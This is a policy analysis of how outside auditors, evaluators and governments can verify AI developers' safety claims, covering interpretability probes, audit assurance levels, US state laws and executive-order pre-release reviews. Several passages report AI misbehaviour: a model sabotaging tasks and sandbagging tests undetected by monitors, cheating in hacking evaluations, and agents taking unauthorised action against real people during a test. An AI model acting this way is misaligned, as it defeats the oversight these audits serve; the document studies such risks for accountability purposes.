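Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers and outside evaluators add three kinds of evidence from a model's internals to the voluntary testing they already do. This evidence could help them assess, for example, the claim that the virology model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The company would train the probe on examples and check whether the probe can identify, from the activations alone, new prompts that should trigger a refusal. In activation patching, researchers replace the activations in one part of the network with those from a different prompt. If the model then stops refusing, that part helps cause the refusal. The third method compares the model before and after safety training to see whether the training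 created the mechanism.

An independent checker would repeat all three inside a secure computing environment to keep the weights secret. It would set minimum scores in advance, such as an AUROC of 0.95 for the probe, and publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

Seth and Sankarapu cite promising early research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such a probe would be very useful in a test where deception is common, but much less useful where it is rare. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged responses would be deceptive.

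A more basic problem is that the proposed pilot doesn't test for hidden objectives. It accepts only claims that a checker can settle with a set of test prompts, such as that the model refuses a certain kind of request. Test prompts can't settle whether a model has a hidden objective. A probe for deception could help, but researchers train it on known examples, so it might miss a form of deception they didn't think to include.

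Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some patching are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that secure environments cannot yet handle the full procedure for the largest models. A developer could also train a model to pass the probe without making it safer. Using three methods makes that harder to do, though all three could miss the same problem.

These are good reasons to run the pilot before making it a legal requirement. In the meantime, regulators could ask for internal evidence that developers already collect, such as Anthropic's measurements of test awareness. Such evidence can't prove that a model is safe, but it can give readers reason to put less weight on a good behavioural result.

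### Claims that tests can support

Defenders of behavioural testing reply that regulators rarely need proof about a model's inner goals, and that aviation and medicine rely on probabilistic evidence. Seth and Sankarapu agree about many narrower claims. Tests can show that a model has an ability, that a hiring tool favours one group of applicants, or that a system withstands a stated set of attacks. They consider Singapore's framework the best example in their inventory because it mostly covers only properties a tester can measure. For the worst risks, they object to the comparison with aviation, because engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail and physics limits what an aircraft can do.

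Tests can also support some claims that an ability is absent. If a small model fails easy biology questions even after experts have trained it to answer them, and it shows no sign of recognising tests, the simplest explanation is that it doesn't know the answers. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and the virology company can no longer use it.

A developer worried about hidden objectives can sometimes claim instead that its controls would contain the model whatever its objectives. Testers can check this by instructing the model to evade the controls and counting its successes. OpenAI did so with Astra and found that the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected by its monitors. It could also deliberately do badly on tests in ways that the monitors missed. These results are unwelcome but much easier to interpret than good behaviour from a model that may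 have detected that it is being observed.

The virology company could therefore replace its claim of "no meaningful help with a biological attack" with one it can defend: "Ten skilled testers spent a month attacking the safeguards on our hosted model and succeeded twice. We fixed both weaknesses, and a second month of testing found no more. We expect attackers to find others, so we monitor use and will repeat this assessment by June 15, 2028." An outsider with enough access could check the testing and the repairs, and a regulator could decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

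## How independent auditors and evaluators check the claims

To check the virology company's revised claim, an outsider has to attack the safeguards again, look through the company's records to see whether ten testers spent a month testing them, and judge whether two successful attacks followed by a month without any justify releasing the model. People tend to call all three jobs auditing, but someone who is good at one may be bad at another.

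### Three different jobs

The time estimates in the table are rough, apart from the last, which comes from the outside review of DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

| Job | What the checker needs to see | Time | Skill | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running tests | The tested version of the model, with and without safeguards, plus the questions and marking rules | Days for a benchmark, weeks for red-teaming | Elicitation and knowledge of the field, here virology | From a few hundred short answers to thousands of long tasks |
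| Examining records and controls | Test logs, release decisions, security settings, and staff to interview | Months | Auditing, computer security, and some idea of how AI companies work | Little if people read the records, a lot if AI does |
| Judging the argument | The full safety case and the evidence behind it | About four person-months | Safety engineering, statistics and knowledge of the field | Little, unless the reviewer wants new tests |

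By re-running a test, auditors can find that the company marked answers wrongly or made too little effort to draw out the model's ability. But they need the company's records to find out whether it tested 20 versions and published the best result, and reading those records can be expensive. The evaluator METR used the equivalent of $400,000 in AI to investigate the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026).

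Auditors and evaluators rarely have time to read everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company's log lists 200 test runs, including ten with bad results that the company left out of its report. An auditor who picks 20 runs at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and an auditor who picks 60 has a 97% chance. These odds apply only if the bad runs are in the log. Sampling the log can't find runs that an employee did on another system and never recorded.

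A company's safety argument can fail even if the company tested honestly and kept complete records, for example if it overlooked the most likely route to an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Its members use these assessments "where appropriate", so each developer decides when it needs one.

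### Access levels

With the lowest level of access, often called black-box, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads the outputs, as a customer does. She can count how often the model fails to answer, but she can't easily tell whether it refused or didn't know the answer. A developer can give her much better access without revealing the model's internals by letting her switch off the filters, compare several versions, read the model's written reasoning, or see the scores the model gives to each possible next word.

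Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. The evaluator might examine part of the network's activity, remove all the safeguards and see samples of the training logs. White-box access includes the weights and activations, so she could train the virology model further, as someone who stole it might, or run the probes and patching experiments described earlier. No level of access to the model shows who approved the release or what objections they heard, so she also needs documents and interviews.

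In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies promised outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Outside testers used to receive the final version of a model shortly before launch, and testing that version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the argument fits what companies have disclosed about the risks of internal use.

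Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Both companies acted voluntarily and chose their own evaluators.

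Placing evaluators inside a company doesn't guarantee useful findings, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses this by having evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising an alarm.

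### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

Some advocates of AI auditing want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer's public chatbot may block dangerous virology requests while a drug company has a preview version without the filter. Engineers may loosen a safety setting the week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help if another program splits the job into harmless-looking steps. Protections on the public service also do little to prevent misuse if a thief can copy the model's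 weights from a research server. At least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What an audit could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides |
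| Moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Careless practice, cherry-picked results, and a mismatch between the tested and released models | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
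| Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the two lower audit levels, auditors can catch mistakes but will probably miss deliberate fraud, so readers need to know an audit's level as well as its conclusion. In a limited audit, auditors might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company could easily advertise this as proof that the model is safe, even though the auditors accepted most of what it told them.

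In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered limited assurance achievable and expected moderate assurance to be possible by mid-2026. They thought the two higher levels might be ready in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain. A limited audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in the state laws, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. Cost is therefore a weak argument against moderate audits of large developers, though finding people to do them is harder than paying for them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models,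 including METR and Apollo Research, and would have more work if governments followed its advice.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusion to expire when its assumptions no longer hold. In the imagined company's calendar, new tools raise the model's score from 61% to 74% in April 2028. An audit from March would no longer describe the product, even if the weights had not changed.

### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

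Levi and colleagues explain that the Illinois audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The virology company already qualifies, so it needs an auditor from January 1, 2028. But the audit is annual and doesn't have to precede a release, so the company could launch its model in March and receive its first audit report months later.

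The auditor must be independent and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor therefore can't own shares in the developer, but can presumably depend on its fees, since the law requires the developer to hire the auditor.

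The audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have detailed standards of this kind, but Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Unless someone writes such criteria before 2028, the first auditors will have to choose many of their own.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists four tasks for the auditor:

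- evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the law;
- assess its internal controls and governance;
- identify material deviations from the law's requirements;
- recommend improvements where appropriate.

Crowell describes the audits as examining "model risks and mitigations", which sounds more like a test of the model. Levi and colleagues, whose account is more detailed and probably more reliable, agree with Cooley that the audits check compliance.

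The Illinois audit is mostly what ARI calls compliance assurance. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, and largely leaves others to judge whether the framework is adequate. If the virology company commits in its framework to a month of attacks by ten testers, the auditor can check the records and report a deviation if only eight took part, even if the model is safe. If the framework doesn't include red-teaming, the company could skip it and still pass. The auditor might recommend better testing, but the law doesn't require her to attack the safeguards.

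The developer must send the auditor's report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the report the public gets. Levi and colleagues describe a redacted copy with a summary, while Crowell mentions only a "high-level summary". A redacted copy would be much more useful, because readers could see where the company had cut text.

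Illinois made earlier testing easier by including the same exemption as California for models shared mainly for evaluation. New York requires even less than Illinois, because a developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out that a developer complies whether it uses rigorous evaluators or consultants who tick boxes.

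### Proposals in Massachusetts and California

A Massachusetts bill would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Three evaluations a year would cost $900,000 to $1.8 million at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for limited assurance. A model released just after one evaluation could go almost four months before the next.

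Anthropic backed the proposal, while Google and OpenAI opposed it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. OpenAI urged legislators in August to copy Illinois instead. As of September 5, 2026, the provision was part of a larger economic development bill, and a conference committee had not yet decided whether to keep it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* contains milder wording that resembles California's, which requires a developer's framework to cover the use of third parties.

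California first addressed the supply of evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The first was enacted on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

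On December 7, 2026, two California legislators introduced bills that would require independent checks of AI developers' claims. AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a well-funded company with little revenue would no longer be exempt from the strictest duties. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The bill would also lower SB 53's threshold for training computation to 10²⁵ operations, the figure the EU uses (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026).

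The other bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that an independent party would have to verify the figures. This is a narrow check of records, but Brundage and colleagues warn that accounting for computing power is technically hard to do well.

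Neither bill is law, and Congress could preempt both. A draft federal bill, not yet formally introduced, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

### What happened when plants stopped paying their own auditors

Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, and Massachusetts would let a developer choose and pay its evaluator. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement can distort the results. Gujarat required certain polluting plants to undergo regular audits, and each plant hired its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system on some of the plants.

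The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Other inspectors repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

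Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors had reported honestly. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Their more honest reports also led the plants to reduce pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

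The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each of random assignment, central payment and repeat visits. The repeat visits worked because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. An AI regulator could do the same for benchmarks by having a second evaluator re-run a random sample of tests, but an auditor's judgement that a safety case holds would be much harder to check this way.

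AB 1's state-assigned evaluators come closest to the Gujarat system. Most other proposals let developers choose their auditors and try to protect independence in other ways. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks that developers neither own nor govern their evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues agree that payment shouldn't depend on the findings but don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract or its access to the models if it writes a harsh report.

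Some professions limit how much an auditor can earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its total fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. It could meet the limit only by finding other kinds of clients, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. But the Forum's members are the developers, so if they controlled the money, auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole. A fund run by a regulator, with compulsory contributions, would be more convincing.

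### Not enough auditors

Three technology industry groups opposed the Illinois audits because certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak. A firm deadline gives people a reason to train as auditors, and Illinois has given them until 2028. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that an earlier draft of SB 53 also delayed its audits to let the auditing industry grow. But a deadline doesn't guarantee that the auditors will be good, and delaying audits doesn't seem to fully answer the objection about missing standards.

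Few people could check the virology company's whole case alone, because they would need to understand viruses, language models, computer security and corporate decision-making. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the combined result, much as a building contractor does. They would also create an accreditation system and a body to inspect the auditors' work and punish bad practice.

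Rules on independence make the shortage worse. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies or have recently worked for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclosed them. A recent employee could do a narrow technical task without leading the audit. This seems a reasonable compromise while the field is small, if readers of the audit report can see who did what.

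### What an auditor may publish

Even an honest auditor is of little use to the public if her contract stops her from publishing what she finds. Developers and outside assessors usually negotiate confidential contracts case by case, and Brundage and colleagues report that some developers have not named their evaluators. A developer can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. If the virology company hired three evaluators and allowed only the most favourable to publish, readers might never learn that the other two existed.

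In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for full editorial control by the evaluator, and for openness about methods, findings, access and the terms of the work. It also asks that evaluators be free to explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and add its objections to the record. An evaluator would still have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

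Auditors may also need permission to warn officials. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 version of AB 1405, the bill on the registry, would have let an auditor disclose a client's information when a regulator officially inquired. That exception helps only if the regulator already knows to ask. Legislators could give auditors a clear right to report a serious danger without being asked.

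### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Many researchers test models without a contract, using the same product as everyone else. A virologist who tries to get dangerous answers out of a chatbot looks much like an attacker, so the company may close her account or accuse her of breaking its terms of use. That risk may deter her from doing the research.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that legislators and developers create targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. Protection would depend on following established best practice, and they want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. A sensible safe harbour might therefore cover a researcher who privately reports a way round the safeguards and gives the company time to fix it, but it shouldn't cover someone who posts the method online together with the model's instructions for growing a virus.

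A safe harbour protects the researcher but doesn't give her more access to the model. She still sees only outputs, and may not know which filters are active. Her work is most useful for finding failures that the company missed, and an auditor is still needed to check the company's own records.

### Secure testing and proof of the model's identity

A developer may fear that an evaluator will leak the model's weights, and the evaluator may fear that the developer will train its next model on the private test questions. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip, can address both worries. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the test. Neither can inspect the other's material, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using software from OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, but only on small systems that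 were not in commercial use.

Simpler methods already work in other industries. Companies considering a merger often let a separate team study confidential papers in a controlled room and report only its conclusions. An AI auditor could likewise work at the developer's office on a monitored laptop. This protects the developer's secrets better than the auditor's, since the developer owns the machines.

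The auditor also has to confirm that customers get the model she tested. A digital fingerprint can show that two files of weights match, but it can't show which file a public service is running, or with what filters and instructions. For moderate assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose using statistical signatures to compare how the tested and released models behave.

For example, the auditor could send the tested model an unusual prompt many times and find that it answers "yes" 70% of the time. Later she sends the same prompt to the public service 1,000 times and gets "yes" 60% of the time. If the model and its settings hadn't changed, the result would typically vary by about 1.4 percentage points, so chance would very rarely produce a ten-point gap. Something has changed, though it may only be the wording of the model's standing instructions.

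A company that recognised the auditor's account could send her requests to the tested model and everyone else's to a different one. She should therefore use ordinary customer accounts, keep her prompts secret and repeat the check at irregular intervals. A stronger method is hardware attestation, in which the chip produces a signed record of what it is running. Brundage and colleagues include it only in their highest level of assurance, which they did not expect to be ready before late 2027.

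## Testing by governments before release

A government can also test a model with its own staff, who aren't paid by the developer and don't rely on its summaries. They can find dangers that the developer missed and so could not have disclosed.

The virology company could lend its model to a government laboratory with the safeguards switched off. The laboratory's biologists may know from classified work which steps delay a real weapons programme, so they can choose better questions. They can also give rival companies' models the same test and read the model's most dangerous answers, which nobody should publish. But the public learns only what the government chooses to release, so outsiders can't tell an excellent secret test from a worthless one, whereas they can see when a published report is thin.

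### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic revealed the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review of the models most capable of hacking.

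The review starts with a classified benchmark of hacking ability, developed by the Treasury, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The three agencies also choose a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model reaches it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while they are still developing a model, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

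The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of these partners. With early access, a bank or power company can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its systems before criminals get a similar tool.

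The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The imagined company gives ten drug companies a preview on February 14, 2028, and launches the model publicly on March 15. If the drug companies counted as trusted partners, the government could get the model as early as January 15, two months before the launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so the company could give the government only three days of access before the preview.

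The virology model might also go unreviewed. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that outscores virologists but hacks poorly would fall below the threshold.

Under the order's express terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing a model. Formally, a developer can skip the review, or release a model that government testers consider dangerous. The order also doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

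The Congressional Research Service points out that the review could miss risks if a major developer declines to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary part of the process, and a White House official said they met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that officials presented the finished framework to selected companies on August 4, and that those present agreed to it.

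The White House did not publish the framework, although policymakers had expected to see the details. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models it covers and who has access to it.

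Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several offices take part. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

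When a model is tested nearly finished, the results apply to what customers will get. But testing this late leaves little time to fix a serious problem and can't protect against risks from the company's own earlier use of the model. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that the official gave no immediate details on how the government will report the results or which measures the tests would use.

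Trump's AI framework excludes open models, which most need testing before release because developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one lobbyist says the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. An unnamed source adds that it relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which China doesn't care about. Both points are probably true, but they don't explain why the framework also excludes American open models.

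The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With this exclusion, reviewing a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few months' head start before an open model with similar skills appears without any review.

### American testing before and after the order

The United States was already testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

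These agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. But the Congressional Research Service found that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

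CAISI may since have become less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing. He argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

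Any pause was incomplete, because CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of a Chinese model three weeks later. In late 2024 the two bodies had announced joint pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so American officials have been willing to discuss such tests publicly before.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on July 23, giving defenders a few days to read it before the weights were due.

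The testers first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In each task, the model tries to turn one flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. But it never reached the most serious outcome, in which attackers can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

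If the 41 tasks were independent trials, Kimi K3's score of zero would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. A score of 20 out of 41 is much too far above that to be due to chance.

The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven.

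One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%. Each attempt also had a limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text), and the UK institute has found elsewhere that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. An attacker who paid for more computing power might do better.

The testers disclosed other limits. The simulated network had no active defenders, didn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and was built with a route for the attack. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

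This short report is more useful than a summary that meets only SB 53's minimum. It names the tests, gives the number of attempts, and compares the model with others under stated conditions. A company's security team could use it to decide how urgently to fix an exposed server. Publishing it apparently didn't require revealing dangerous details, which weakens the argument that results on American models have to stay secret.

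### What Britain publishes

The UK institute also works with developers voluntarily, but it regularly publishes findings about leading American models. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which suggests that similar scores may be unreliable. It has also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their internal models by attacking them, and has published early lessons.

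During one of the institute's own routine hacking evaluations in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, changed its security, and later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software. Government testing can therefore create some of the danger it is meant to measure. If a secret programme had a similar accident, outsiders might never hear of it or learn how to prevent another.

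Publishing test results can weaken a voluntary programme, because a developer that expects an embarrassing report may offer less access next time. Several leading American developers have kept working with the UK institute despite its reports, so the risk seems manageable so far.

### The case for secrecy

A government has good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A hacking benchmark may contain unpatched software flaws or describe methods attackers could copy. A leak could spoil the test for later models. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. Companies may also hand over more sensitive material if they trust the government to keep it confidential.

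These are reasons to classify the tasks, the model's answers and perhaps the exact threshold, but not to hide what "state of the art" means, how long a review lasted, or who the trusted partners are. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details should stay classified but wants specific restrictions instead of secrecy about the whole process.

Cato argues that an evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a company's claim of safety. If people don't know who the evaluators are or what they tested, they have to take the government's word as well as the company's, and they may suspect that political favour helped one model through or held another back. Cato goes too far when it concludes that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. A secret test still protects people if it leads a company to fix a dangerous flaw, although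 it gives the public no good reason to trust the next model.

Secrecy also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### One agency and a few large companies

Under the order, the NSA helps write the standard and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the NSA set the threshold too high, dangerous models would go unreviewed. The director has to consult other officials, which should help a little, but they all belong to the same administration.

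Companies also don't have equal access to the rules. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that they argued secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, since officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings. A large developer can allow for the review in its launch plans, but a start-up may not know whether it needs to. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that companies without a briefing would find it complicated to decide whether to opt in. Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, so the disadvantage is greatest for a newcomer close to the frontier.

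### How voluntary is the review?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them. He cited the fear that foreign intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

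Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had allowed the company to proceed with a broad release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, therefore calls the review voluntary "in name only". The think tank leans left, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the programme as a de facto involuntary system of preapproval.

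Both events came before the framework was finished. A company that has just seen the government take a rival's models off the market has a strong reason to agree to a limited launch, though OpenAI might have done so without the Anthropic case. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use the same unwritten power to favour a friendly company or to give one political party early access to a model before an election.

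Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a licence without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Informal pressure is harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to a request has no government refusal that it can appeal, and it may not want to sue an agency that will review its next model.

### Ways to open the review

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors while keeping the benchmark classified. It suggests research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. But these centres depend on government funding, so they would be more likely to catch a technical error than to resist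 political pressure. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for a trusted partner.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether the review applies to them. The detailed tests would stay classified. Developers could try to stay just under the threshold, but regulators could move it as models change.

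The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and allow judicial review whenever an administration restricts a model. The government could also publish a short notice after each review, giving the model's name, the dates, the kinds of risk tested and whether the developer had fixed the problems found. This would reveal nothing about how to carry out an attack, and it would make it harder for the government to treat one company more harshly than another unnoticed.

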